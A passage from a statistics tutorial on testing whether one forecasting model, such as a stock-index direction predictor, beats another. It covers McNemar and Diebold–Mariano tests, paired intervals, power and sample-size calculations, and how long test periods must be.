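The last column shows that the uncorrected chi-square form can give p-values that are too small. Five fair tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time (2 in 32), but this form gives a 5-to-0 split a p-value of 0.025. A 4-to-0 split would also count as significant (*p* = 0.046), although four fair tosses all land the same way 12.5% of the time.

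Fagerland and colleagues advise against the exact and continuity-corrected forms of McNemar's test. They calculated false-positive rates at the 0.05 level for 9,595 combinations of sample size, success rate and association between the paired results, with up to 100 pairs. The uncorrected form exceeded 5% in 29% of the combinations, but never went above 5.4%. The mid-p form never exceeded 5%. The exact form stayed below 3.7% and averaged 2.0%, so it has less power to detect real differences.

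These results are consistent with the 5-to-0 example because the false-positive rates are averages over samples with different numbers of discordant pairs. The uncorrected form gives a false positive 12.5% of the time when there are exactly four discordant pairs, 3.1% when there are six, and never when there are three. The average rate is acceptable, but a researcher with a 5-to-0 split knows there are five discordant pairs, and the p-value of 0.025 is wrong for that case.

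*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, uses the exact form when there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs and the continuity-corrected form otherwise. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for evaluating medical AI, notes that researchers often prefer mid-p in small and moderate samples. The exact form is the most cautious choice for a main claim because its false-positive rate cannot exceed the chosen significance level. With a few hundred discordant days, the forms give nearly the same result. With fewer, a researcher should choose a form before seeing the result, because the 16-to-6 split is significant under only two of them.

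*evalci* also includes a permutation test, which randomly flips the sign of each item's difference between the models and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the real one. When every answer is either right or wrong, this is the exact McNemar test, because the flips only affect discordant days, when one model is right and the other wrong, and each of those days is equally likely to be credited to either model.

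### An interval for the gain

The p-value does not show how large or small the true gain could be. The appendix of *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives a simple formula for the standard error of a paired gain:

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*c* − *b*)²/*n*)/*n*.

For the ensemble, the standard error is √(75 − 25/500)/500 = 0.0173, or 1.73 points. The 95% interval for the gain is 1.0 ± 1.96 × 1.73 points, or −2.4 to +4.4 points. The data are consistent with the ensemble being either much better or clearly worse than the LSTM.

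If the researcher had ignored the pairing, the standard error would have been √(0.53 × 0.47/500 + 0.54 × 0.46/500) = 0.0315, giving an interval of one point plus or minus 6.2 points. Two models with these accuracies but independent errors would have about 249 discordant days, and putting 249 into the paired formula gives the same 6.2 points. The actual models had only 75 discordant days, which makes the paired interval narrower because its width is roughly proportional to the square root of that number.

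How much pairing helps depends on how similar the models are. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, which compares language models before and after further training, the paired standard errors were between 18% and 91% of the unpaired ones. An ensemble that contains the LSTM usually agrees with it on most days, so pairing tends to reduce the standard error of such comparisons by a lot.

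The simple formula has the same weakness as the uncorrected chi-square test when there are few discordant days. For a 5-to-0 split in 500 days, it gives an interval from 0.1 to 1.9 points, which excludes zero even though the exact p-value is above 0.05. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness* puts an asterisk beside gains whose interval excludes zero, and a 4-to-0 split on its 100 questions would get one. The Newcombe interval is a better default, and *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* reports it alongside the exact test. It combines the Wilson intervals of the two separate scores and allows for the correlation between them. For the running example, the Newcombe interval is also −2.4 to +4.4 points.

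### The smallest p-value a gain can have

If a paper reports only the two accuracies and the length of the test, readers can calculate the net gain in days but not the number of discordant days. The net gain still limits how strong the evidence can be, because if the new model is right on *k* more days than the old one, the exact two-sided p-value cannot be lower than 2¹⁻ᵏ.

The limit comes from the best possible case, in which the old model is never right on a day when the new one is wrong. There are then *k* discordant days, and the new model is right on all of them. The probability that *k* fair coin tosses all come up heads is (1/2)ᵏ, and doubling it for the two-sided test gives a p-value of 2¹⁻ᵏ.

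Every other split with the same net gain has extra pairs of discordant days, with one day in each pair going to each model. To prove the limit, it is enough to show that two extra tosses never make a lead of *k* or more less likely, where the lead is the number of heads minus the number of tails. Two tosses raise the lead by two with probability 1/4, lower it by two with probability 1/4 and otherwise leave it unchanged. The lead can only take every second value, because the number of tosses fixes whether it is odd or even. A lead of at least *k* can therefore disappear only if it was exactly *k* and both new tosses were tails. A new one can appear only if the lead was exactly *k* − 2 and both tosses were heads. The probability of a lead of at least *k* changes by

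¼ × [P(lead = *k* − 2) − P(lead = *k*)].

With a fair coin, leads closer to zero are more likely, and *k* − 2 is at least as close to zero as *k* when *k* is at least 1. The change is therefore never negative, so the p-value is lowest when there are no extra pairs.

A net gain of five days has an exact two-sided p-value of at least 2⁻⁴ = 0.0625, so the ensemble's lead could not have reached the 0.05 level however the discordant days had split. A net gain of six days can have a p-value as low as 0.031. Six days are one percentage point of 600, so a one-point gain on a test shorter than 600 days cannot be significant at the 0.05 level. Significance at the 0.01 level needs a net gain of at least eight days, which for a one-point gain means a test of at least 800 days. Weinberg's LSTM and Decision Transformer were less than three days apart, so if both models forecast the same days, the exact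 p-value was at least 0.25.

The lowest possible p-value is half as large in a mid-p or one-sided exact test as in a two-sided exact test, so a 5-to-0 split would pass at 0.031. But this best case is hardly realistic in any of these tests, because the ensemble would have to disagree with the LSTM on only 1% of days and be right every time. With a more typical number of disagreements, a one-point gain would need a test far longer than 600 days to reach significance.

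### Random forest against XGBoost

Chen used McNemar's test to compare the random forest and XGBoost on the fund that tracks the S&P 500. The random forest correctly predicted the direction of the close on 22 more days out of 799, a lead of 2.75 percentage points. Chen reports a McNemar statistic of 3.150 and a p-value of 0.076, but not the number of discordant days, when only one of the two models was right.

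If Chen used the continuity correction, the statistic of 3.150 equals (22 − 1)² divided by the number of discordant days, which gives 140 days. Without the correction, the result would be 153.7, which is not a whole number. Chen also compared the two models on whether the day's high and low would exceed the previous day's, and those statistics also give whole numbers with the correction, so Chen almost certainly used it. The counts in the table are calculated from Chen's accuracies and statistics.

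| Forecast | Random forest right | XGBoost right | Lead | Discordant days | Split | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 489 | 467 | 2.75 points | 140 | 81 to 59 | 0.076 |
| High | 555 | 511 | 5.51 points | 114 | 79 to 35 | below 0.001 |
| Low | 545 | 516 | 3.63 points | 119 | 74 to 45 | 0.010 |

For the close, the paired interval runs from −0.1 to +5.6 points, which barely includes zero and includes many gains that would matter a great deal to a forecaster. If two of XGBoost's 59 days had gone the other way, the p-value would have been 0.035. The random forest is probably more accurate at predicting the close, but the evidence falls a little short of the usual threshold.

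Comparing two models' separate intervals can miss a difference that a paired test detects. For the low, the random forest's interval is 65.0% to 71.4% and XGBoost's is 61.3% to 67.9%, so they overlap by almost three points. An unpaired test gives a p-value of 0.12, but the paired test gives 0.010 because the two models were both right or both wrong on 680 of the 799 days. The intervals for the high also overlap, although the paired test gives a p-value below 0.001.

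### The Diebold–Mariano test

McNemar's test applies only when each forecast is right or wrong. In 1995, Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a test for any measure of error, or loss, such as the squared or absolute difference between forecast and outcome. The test begins with the loss differential, the first model's loss on each day minus the second model's loss on the same day. If the two sets of forecasts are equally good in the long run, the loss differential averages zero. The test statistic is

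DM = average loss differential/standard error of that average,

and in large samples it follows a standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis.

Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, stresses how little the test assumes. The loss differential must have a constant mean and variance over time, and the correlation between its values on two days may depend only on how far apart the days are. The forecasts can come from any source, including surveys and expert judgment. Shocks that hurt both forecasts often cancel out of the differential, so the assumption is more plausible for the differential than for either model's errors. Diebold recommends checking the assumption by plotting the differential and looking for trends and breaks. If the differential is correlated from one day to the next, the standard error has to allow for that.

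Directional accuracy corresponds to a loss of 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a right one. In the running example, the LSTM's loss minus the ensemble's is +1 on 40 days, −1 on 35 days and 0 on the other 425. The average is 0.01. The variance is 75/500 − 0.01² = 0.1499, so the standard error is √(0.1499/500) = 0.0173, the same as in the paired interval. Dividing the average by the standard error gives a DM statistic of 0.5775, while the square root of McNemar's uncorrected statistic is 0.5774. They differ only because McNemar's test calculates the variance using the null hypothesis's average of zero instead of 0.01.

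The normal distribution is less accurate in small samples. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a correction in 1997, which Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, set out. For *T* forecasts, each made *h* periods ahead, it multiplies the DM statistic by

√[(*T* + 1 − 2*h* + *h*(*h* − 1)/*T*)/*T*]

and compares the result with Student's *t* distribution with *T* − 1 degrees of freedom, which has thicker tails than the normal. For 500 forecasts made one day ahead, the factor is 0.999 and the correction makes no practical difference. For 24 monthly forecasts made six months ahead, the factor is 0.77, and the statistic has to exceed 2.07 instead of 1.96 to be significant at the 0.05 level.

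At long horizons, the original test can fail to produce a result. It estimates the variance by adding up correlations between nearby days, and in a small sample the total can be negative, which leaves no standard error to divide by. In simulations of forecasts six periods ahead, Harvey and colleagues found negative estimates about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and more than 40% of the time with eight. Forecasts one day ahead do not have this problem, because the estimate is then an ordinary variance.

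### Better prices without clearly better directions

Chen also used the Diebold–Mariano test to compare the squared errors of the random forest's and XGBoost's price forecasts. For closing prices, the statistic was 3.657, with a p-value below 0.001. The two models therefore differ very clearly in squared error, but not quite significantly by the other measure on the same 799 days.

The tests use different information. Suppose the fund closed at $400 yesterday and closes at $404 today. If XGBoost forecasts $401 and the random forest $403, both are right about the direction, so the day doesn't affect the result of McNemar's test. But their squared errors are 9 and 1, a large advantage for the random forest. Chen's models were both right or both wrong about direction on 659 days, and the directional comparison uses none of those days.

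McNemar's test counts only the days when one model gets the direction right and the other gets it wrong, and these days add noise. Suppose the price closes at $400 one day and $404 the next. If XGBoost forecast $399.90 for the second day and the random forest forecast $400.10, the forecasts were practically the same, and so were their squared errors, 16.8 and 15.2. But only the random forest got the direction right, so the test gives that day as much weight as one on which the models disagreed by $10.

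The random forest's mean squared error was 17.6 against XGBoost's 21.9, a reduction of about 20%. Squared error gives great weight to the largest misses, so a few turbulent days could produce such a gap. But the random forest also had a lower average absolute error ($3.31 against $3.74), and that measure gives large misses less weight. The improvement in price forecasts therefore seems fairly general.

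None of this makes the random forest's lead in directional accuracy significant. A model can predict prices better than another without predicting direction better, for instance by making smaller errors on days when both models' forecasts are on the correct side of yesterday's close. A researcher who claims better directional accuracy therefore has to test it directly. The researcher should also choose the measure before testing, because running both tests and reporting only the one with the lower p-value is selective reporting.

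### When one model contains the other

Researchers often extend an existing model with new inputs. The smaller model is nested in the larger one if setting some of the larger model's parameters to zero turns it into the smaller one. For example, a regression of tomorrow's return on today's return forecasts the average return every day if its slope is zero. Similarly, the LSTM is nested in an ensemble that includes it and has weights fitted to the data, since the other members' weights could all be zero.

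If the extra parameters are useless, their true values are zero and the two models are the same. But the larger model has to estimate those zeros from limited data, and the estimation errors add noise to its forecasts. In a linear regression, each useless input adds roughly 1/*R* of the variance of returns to the expected squared error, where *R* is the number of training days. With 1,000 training days, ten useless inputs add about 1%, which is as large as the predictable share of variance that gives a directional accuracy of 53.2%.

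Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, show how to remove this penalty from a comparison of squared errors. If *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the forecasts of the smaller and larger models and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are their errors, then

*e*₁² − *e*₂² = −2*e*₁(*f*₁ − *f*₂) − (*f*₁ − *f*₂)².

When the extra inputs are useless, the first term on the right averages about zero. The second is negative whenever the forecasts differ, so the larger model is expected to have the higher average squared error. Clark and West add (*f*₁ − *f*₂)² back to each day's difference and test whether the adjusted average is above zero. The test is one-sided, with a threshold of 1.645 at the 0.05 level.

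Without the adjustment, the Diebold–Mariano test rarely favors the larger model. Clark and West ran 48 sets of simulations in which the extra inputs were useless, using a one-sided test at the 0.10 level. The median false-positive rate was below 0.01 for the unadjusted test and about 0.08 for the adjusted one. Because the unadjusted test is so strict, it will also miss many real improvements. If it does favor the larger model, though, the evidence is stronger than usual, as a contributor to Estima's forum thread *DMARIANO* points out for short-horizon forecasts.

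Pitarakis (2023), in *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test*, explains that if the extra inputs are useless and the training data keep growing, the two models' forecasts become identical. The average loss differential and its standard error then both shrink toward zero, and their ratio, the Diebold–Mariano statistic, need not follow a normal distribution. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, avoid this problem by adding a random perturbation to the statistic's numerator and denominator.

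A significant Clark–West result is evidence only that the extra inputs contain useful information, which a forecaster could exploit with accurate enough parameter estimates. The larger model's actual forecasts may still have been worse than the smaller model's. Someone choosing a model to use tomorrow will have to rely on imperfect estimates, and the noise in them will make the forecasts less accurate.

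*Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006) introduces a test for comparing two forecasting methods, where a method includes the estimation procedure and the choice of training data as well as the model. The null hypothesis is that information available today does not help predict which method will do better tomorrow. This can be false even if both methods are equally accurate on average, for example if one does better in calm markets and the other in turbulent ones.

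*Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues, 2020) describes the Giacomini–White test as a regression of the loss differential on information from the day before, such as its own previous value. A regression on a constant alone gives the Diebold–Mariano test. The Giacomini–White test can compare nested models, but only if the training window does not grow with the sample. A moving window of the latest 1,000 days meets this condition, but Chen's procedure of retraining on all earlier data does not. The random forest and XGBoost are not nested, however, so the shrinking standard error is not a concern in comparing them.

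The theory behind the Giacomini–White test is not settled. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* argues that its null hypothesis cannot be true when researchers estimate the models on a moving window. If so, rejecting the null would not reliably show that one method forecasts better than the other.

Nesting also affects comparisons of directional accuracy. If a model of returns gives its inputs no effect, it forecasts the same average gain every day, which makes it the always-up rule. If the inputs are useless but the model estimates their effects anyway, noise in the estimates will sometimes turn an "up" forecast into a "down" one. In a market that rises on 53.4% of days, the always-up rule will be right on 53.4% of those discordant days, so the larger model will tend to do worse in McNemar's test. Clark and West's adjustment does not remove this disadvantage,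 because it is for squared error. No adjustment is needed to test whether the model's actual "up" and "down" calls beat the always-up rule, since the wrong calls are part of the model's performance.

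## Working out how long the test period must be

A test must cover at least 600 days for a one-point gain to have any chance of significance at the 0.05 level, and many more for it to have a good chance. Before running the test, a researcher can calculate how many from the size of the gain to be detected, the daily noise in the comparison and the desired power. The usual choice is 80% power, which means a one-in-five risk of missing a real gain of that size.

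### The sample-size formula

An estimated gain has a standard error of *s*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of independent test days and *s* is the standard deviation of a single day's contribution. In a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, the estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gain were exactly that large, about half of all tests would fall short. For 80% of them to succeed, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center. The total is 2.80 standard errors, the figure that Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, also give for 80% power. Setting the true gain δ equal to 2.80*s*/√*n* and solving for *n* gives

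*n* = 7.85 × *s*²/δ².

For one model tested against a fixed 50%, *s*² is 0.25. Distinguishing a true accuracy of 51% from 50% takes 7.85 × 0.25/0.01², or about 19,600 days, which is 78 years at 252 trading days a year. A one-sided test uses 6.18 instead of 7.85, which shortens the period to 61 years. Because the formula divides by the square of the gain, a two-point gain needs a quarter as many days as a one-point gain, and a half-point gain needs four times as many.

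For two models that forecast the same days, *s*² is the variance of the daily loss differential. As in the Diebold–Mariano calculation for the running example, this equals *d* − δ², where *d* is the discordant share, the fraction of days that are discordant. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, use this result to plan tests of compressed language models, and drop δ² because it is tiny when the gain is small. That leaves

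*n* = 7.85 × *d*/δ².

The two models in the running example disagreed on 15% of days. At that rate, detecting a one-point gain takes about 11,800 days, or 47 years. If they disagreed on only 5% of days, it would take about 3,900 days, or 16 years. A rate of 15% is realistic for two models of different designs, since Chen's random forest and XGBoost disagreed on 14% to 18% of days.

The same formula applies to a comparison with the always-up rule. The ensemble disagreed with that rule on 19.8% of days. At that rate of disagreement, showing that a model is one percentage point more accurate than the rule requires a 62-year test period.

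### How agreement between models shortens the test

The discordant share depends on how strongly the models' successes are correlated. Let ρ be the correlation between their daily scores of 1 (right) and 0 (wrong). Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, writes the variance of the daily difference as

*s*² = *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) − 2ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)],

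where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. When both are close to 50%, each *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.25, and the formula shrinks to (1 − ρ)/2. For small gains, this is also the discordant share. The correlation in the running example is 0.70, which gives the 15% in the table of results.

| Correlation between correct answers | Discordant share | Days needed for a one-point gain | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
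| 0 | 50% | 39,200 | 156 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 19,600 | 78 |
| 0.7 | 15% | 11,800 | 47 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 3,900 | 16 |
| 0.96 | 2% | 1,600 | 6 |

The first row also gives the number of days required if the pairing is ignored. Using the pairing divides that number by 1/(1 − ρ), which is 2 at a correlation of 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 25 at 0.96. Pairing therefore helps most when the models nearly always agree. In 40 comparisons between language models on public test questions, Kotawala found that pairing typically cut the required number of questions by a factor of 2.15, ranging from 1.33 to 5.39.

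Kotawala also warns against the shortcut of multiplying the sample size for a single score by 1 − ρ. This gives half the correct number because the difference between two scores contains the noise of both. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, the shortcut gives 515 questions instead of 1,028. In the running example, it would give 23 years instead of 47.

Small changes to an existing model are therefore easier to test than a new design. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, found that one type of change affected the correctness of only 2.5% to 7.5% of answers. A three-point gain from this type of change was stronger evidence of a real improvement than a 3.5-point gain from a change that altered more answers.

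This advantage has a limit, because the gain cannot exceed the discordant share. To gain one percentage point, a model that differs on 15% of days must be right on 53% of those days. If it differs on only 5%, it must be right on 60% of them, and if it differs on 1%, it must be right every time. Even then, an exact test needs about 790 days for 80% power.

A researcher can estimate the discordant share from the validation period. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) compared 144 systems on a reading-comprehension benchmark and found a correlation of 0.99 between agreement rates on validation and test questions. Markets change more than sets of questions do, so it is safer to plan with a somewhat higher share than the one measured on the validation days.

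### What a test of a given length can detect

Most researchers have a fixed amount of data and want to know what it can show. Turning the formula around gives the smallest gain that a test will detect with 80% power:

smallest detectable gain = 2.80 × *s*/√*n*.

| Length of test | One model against a fixed 50% | Two models, 15% discordant | Two models, 5% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (252 days) | 8.8 points | 6.8 points | 3.9 points |
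| 2 years (500 days) | 6.3 points | 4.9 points | 2.8 points |
| 10 years (2,520 days) | 2.8 points | 2.2 points | 1.2 points |
| 20 years (5,040 days) | 2.0 points | 1.5 points | 0.9 points |

Only the last entry is below one point. In a one-year test, a model needs a true accuracy of almost 59% to have a good chance of being distinguished from a coin flip. Even a decade is too short to detect a one-point gain reliably at either discordant share.

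Chen's random forest led XGBoost by 2.75 points, which was not a significant difference. By the formula, the smallest gain the test could detect with 80% power was about 4.1 points. Detecting a true gain of 2.75 points with the same power would have required about 1,800 trading days, or seven years.

Long forecast horizons worsen the shortage because a test period contains few separate outcomes. When forecasting 128 trading days ahead, Cheung had between 3 and 20 discordant pairs in each test period. With five pairs or fewer, an exact two-sided test cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level. Cheung reported the results at that horizon but made no claim about their significance.

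A significant result does not prove that the test was long enough. Kotawala describes two language models that were 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions, with a p-value of 0.049. A barely significant estimate is 1.96 standard errors from zero, but 80% power requires a true gap of 2.80 standard errors. The square of 1.96/2.80 is 0.49, so the test had about half the questions needed to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. If the true gap were 0.46 points, a repeat of the test would be significant only about half the time.

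### Exaggerated gains and wrong signs

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. Suppose the ensemble's true advantage over the LSTM is one point, and researchers repeat the 500-day test many times on new days. The standard error is 1.73 points, so the true gain is only *t* = 0.58 standard errors. The power is

Φ(*t* − 1.96) + Φ(−*t* − 1.96) = 0.083 + 0.006 = 0.089,

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. About 9% of the tests would be significant. An exact test would have slightly less power.

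To be significant, an estimate must be at least 1.96 × 1.73 = 3.4 points from zero. Every significant estimate is therefore at least 3.4 times the size of the true effect, and the average one is about 4.2 times its size. The second term in the power formula is the chance of a significant result in the wrong direction. Dividing it by the total power shows that about 6% of significant results would favor the LSTM.

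Gelman and Carlin call these two problems Type M (magnitude) and Type S (sign) errors. Neither matters much at 80% power, where significant estimates are on average only 12% too large and almost never have the wrong sign. Exaggeration becomes a serious problem when power falls below about 50%, and wrong signs become one below about 10%.

Their main example is a survey of 2,972 people, in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The difference of eight points had a standard error of 3.3 points and a p-value of 0.015. But earlier research on births had mostly found differences of about one point or less. If the true difference were one point, a significant estimate would be eight times too large on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time, which the p-value alone does not show.

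The assumed gain has to come from outside the test, because an estimate that has just passed a significance threshold is likely to overstate the true gain. For daily index direction, even one point may be optimistic. With a true gain of half a point, the running example has 6% power, and about a fifth of significant results have the wrong sign. So a published gain of four points from a two-year test is compatible with a true gain of one point or less, especially if researchers tend to publish only significant results.

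Card and colleagues reached similar conclusions by simulation. They assumed that a new language model was two points more accurate than an old one and that the two agreed on 90% of 500 test items. McNemar's test had a power of about 25%, and significant results exaggerated the gain by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 items, power rose to nearly 80% and the exaggeration fell to a factor of 1.1. The formula gives a power of 29% for 500 items, probably because the simulated test was stricter than the normal approximation.

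In *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, Lakens and colleagues (2026) argue that these quantities are useful for teaching but do little to help researchers design studies. They prefer to report the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that would be significant, which is 3.4 points in the running example. They also recommend testing whether an effect exceeds a chosen minimum instead of zero. This suits forecasting, where a tiny gain may have no practical use, but such a test needs even more data. If the true gain is one point, showing that it exceeds half a point takes about four times as many days as showing that it exceeds zero.

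### How long tests are in practice

The best recent count of test lengths comes from a neighboring field. In *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, Zhang (2026) audited 91 papers, mostly on trading with language models. Zhang first fixed the list of papers, the questions, five predictions and the analysis script. Language models then answered ten questions about each paper's main experiment and had to support their answers with quotations, which a script checked against the text. A second, independent pass over 18 papers agreed with the first on test length in 94% of cases.

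Of the 75 papers with a trading test, 69 stated its length. The median length was 12 months, and the middle half ranged from 6 to 36 months. Eighteen papers, about a quarter, tested for six months or less. For forecasts of a single index's direction, a 12-month test can reliably detect an accuracy above 50% only if it is at least 8.8 percentage points higher. For a 36-month test, the minimum is about 5 points.

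These counts are only a rough guide to index forecasting. Zhang's papers come from a curated collection instead of a systematic search, and most of them measure trading profit. The median test covered 69 assets, which yields more forecasts per month than a single index, although 20 of the 54 papers that stated a number used ten assets or fewer. Researchers testing language models also have a reason to use short test periods, because a model's training data may describe any market event from before that data ended. This reason doesn't apply to a small network trained only on prices.

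Zhang had predicted that papers with shorter tests would report better headline results, measured by the Sharpe ratio (return relative to its volatility). Only 13 papers gave a usable figure in the abstract or conclusion, and the correlation was −0.10 (p = 0.36). Thirteen papers are far too few to settle whether short tests produce inflated claims in this literature.

In a live test, the outcomes can't have been in a model's training data, but the test takes as long as the period it covers. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading systems based on language models, describes DeepFund, which ran for 24 trading days. One of DeepFund's nine models made money while the S&P 500 fell 6.9%.

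Index studies often have longer test periods, though still far short of 47 years. Weinberg used 286 predictions, Chen used 800 days, and Sitaula and Opitz used 966. *XGBoost Forecasting of NEPSE Index Log Returns with Walk Forward Validation* (2026), which forecasts Nepal's stock index, has a test period of a little over three years.

Some older studies used much shorter test periods. *Stock market index prediction using artificial neural network* (Hedayati Moghaddam, Hedayati Moghaddam and Esfandyari, 2016) had 99 days of NASDAQ data and kept the last 29 for testing. It also describes a random split with 20% of the days for testing, which would be even fewer and would mix earlier and later days. The paper measured how closely forecasts tracked the level of the index, not its direction. A directional forecaster tested on 29 days would need a true accuracy of roughly 75% to have a good chance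 of showing that it is better than a coin toss.

### Testing over decades

Walk-forward testing is the most direct way to get more test days from one index. The researcher trains a model on the earliest data and tests it on the next stretch, then moves the training cutoff forward, retrains and tests again. Joining the test stretches gives one long record of forecasts, each made by a model trained only on earlier data.

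*Forecast Accuracy Is Not Trading Profit* (2026), a study of small neural networks for stock returns, shows the procedure with two steps. The first trains on data through 2020, validates on 2021 and tests on the 251 trading days of 2022. The second moves everything forward a year and tests on the 250 trading days of 2023. The two test years cover a falling market and a recovery, so a model that works in only one of them is less likely to look good overall.

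Adding even one more test period can change a conclusion. *Cross-Bond Panel Learning for Next-Day Price Forecasting of Chinese Convertible Bonds* (2026) tested neural networks in three successive half-years of 116 to 125 days. In the first, the larger network's squared error was 0.5% lower than a no-change forecast's. In the next two, it was 0.4% and 2.4% higher. The early gain was not statistically significant, but a researcher who had stopped after the first half-year could have presented the network as an improvement.

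Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, tested language-model trading strategies over two decades and more than 100 stocks, including companies that had since left the market. Earlier papers had mostly used periods of three months to two years, and several covered fewer than ten stocks. Most of the reported advantages disappeared in the longer, broader test. The strategies were too cautious in rising markets and took heavy losses in falling ones.

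Decades of testing may still not be enough to detect a one-point gain. Chen's data on the S&P 500 fund cover 7,837 trading days from 1993 to 2024. Using the first ten years for training leaves about 5,300 days for testing, enough to detect a gain of 1.5 points at a discordant share of 15%, or 0.9 points at 5%. The index has existed in its present form since 1957, so 47 years of test days are available in principle, but many common inputs don't go back that far. The VIX index of expected volatility, for example, starts in 1990.

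Walk-forward testing also takes computing time. Retraining a network once a year over 20 years takes 20 training runs for each model, and Chen's method of retraining every day would need about 5,000. A long test can also be less relevant to the present, because it measures the average gain over its whole period, and an edge that existed in the 1990s may have since disappeared. Someone who wants to use a model now may care most about the last few years, but that period is too short to test on its own.

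### Intraday data and more markets

A US trading day lasts six and a half hours, so forecasts of five-minute moves give 78 outcomes a day instead of one. If these were independent, a one-point gain at a 15% discordant share would take about seven months to detect. But the result would apply only to five-minute moves, and a model that predicts those better may be no better at predicting tomorrow's close. Seven months may also cover only one kind of market. Intraday data are therefore a poor substitute for a longer test of daily forecasts, though they work well for testing intraday ones.

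Testing on several indices adds outcomes while keeping the daily horizon. Ten indices over five years give 12,600 outcomes, more than the 11,800 needed to detect a one-point gain. But stock markets tend to move together, so these outcomes carry less information than 12,600 independent ones would. Pooling also changes the question from whether the new model is better on the S&P 500 to whether it is better on average across ten markets. An improvement specific to one market could disappear in the average.

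*Short-horizon mean reversion in cryptocurrency markets* (2026) shows how much pooling stocks can help in testing for an effect they share. The study compares short-term predictability in cryptocurrencies and 187 stocks using the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A model without skill has an AUC of 0.5. For the median stock, the test could detect an excess over 0.5 with 99% power only if the excess was at least 0.033. For the average of all 187 stocks, the study could rule out an excess of more than about 0.0007. This excludes any sizable effect shared by all the stocks, but a few individual stocks could still be more predictable.

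### Scoring the size of errors

A researcher can also get more information from the same days by replacing right-or-wrong scores with a continuous loss, such as squared error.

The possible saving is large under favorable assumptions. Suppose an old model has a true accuracy of 53%, and a new one uses additional information to reach 54%. Suppose also that returns and forecasts follow bell curves and that both models scale their forecasts correctly. The new model then explains about 0.69 percentage points more of the variation in returns, and the two models disagree about direction on 23% of days. Detecting the gain by scoring each forecast only as right or wrong would take about 18,000 trading days, or 72 years.

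For squared error, let *g* = 0.0069 be the increase in the explained share. Measured in units of the variance of returns, the average daily difference in squared error is *g*, and its standard deviation is about 2√*g*. Putting these into the general formula gives

*n* = 7.85 × 4*g*/*g*² = 7.85 × 4/*g*,

or about 4,600 days. That is 18 years instead of 72. Clark and West's adjusted test doubles the average difference without changing its standard deviation much, so it needs only about 1,150 days, less than five years, though it tests the added information and not the model's actual forecasts.

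In *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, Ashley (2003) simulated forecast errors to find how much a model must reduce squared error for the improvement to be significant. Even a 20% reduction typically needed more than 100 observations, unless the two models' errors were strongly correlated. In one example with real data, a model of quarterly growth in the Dow Jones index was compared with a forecast of no change. Over 96 quarters, the model's squared error was 16% lower, with a p-value of 0.06. A good model of daily index returns explains a percent or two of the variation, so tests need thousands of days.

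Another drawback is that squared error gives large misses heavy weight. Ashley describes two models of US wheat consumption tested on 16 quarters. The better model's squared error was 19% lower, and the difference looked significant, with repeated resampling giving p-values between 0.003 and 0.03. With one unusual quarter removed, the reduction was 15% and the p-values ranged from 0.03 to 0.14. Daily returns also have outliers, and one crash can affect squared error more than months of ordinary trading.

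The main drawback is that the test no longer measures direction. For example, a model that learned the correlation Portnaya found between successive returns could have a significantly lower squared error without predicting rises and falls any better.

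## Allowing for dependent days and changing markets

The formulas for intervals and test lengths assume that each test day's result is independent of the others. This is nearly true for one-day forecasts of a single index, but false when each forecast covers several days or when a researcher pools markets that move together. In those cases, a test can contain far less information than the same number of independent forecasts would.

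### When daily results are independent

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right each day, whatever happened on earlier days. Each day then halves the probability of the sequence so far, so every sequence of 500 right and wrong forecasts is equally likely, as with a fair coin. The number of correct days therefore follows the binomial distribution, so the binomial test is exact.

This argument does not depend on the size of the moves, so turbulent days can cluster without affecting the test. According to *Pair copula constructions of point-optimal sign-based tests* (2021), if the median return, given the past, is always zero, the signs of the returns are independent even when their volatility changes. Campbell and Dufour (1995), in *Exact Nonparametric Orthogonality and Random Walk Tests*, proved that sign-based tests keep their chosen false-positive rate when the variance of returns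 changes or returns do not follow a bell curve.

McNemar's test has a similar condition. On each discordant day, each model must have a 50% chance of being the correct one, whatever happened before. Discordant days can cluster, as long as their timing doesn't depend on which model was correct on earlier ones.

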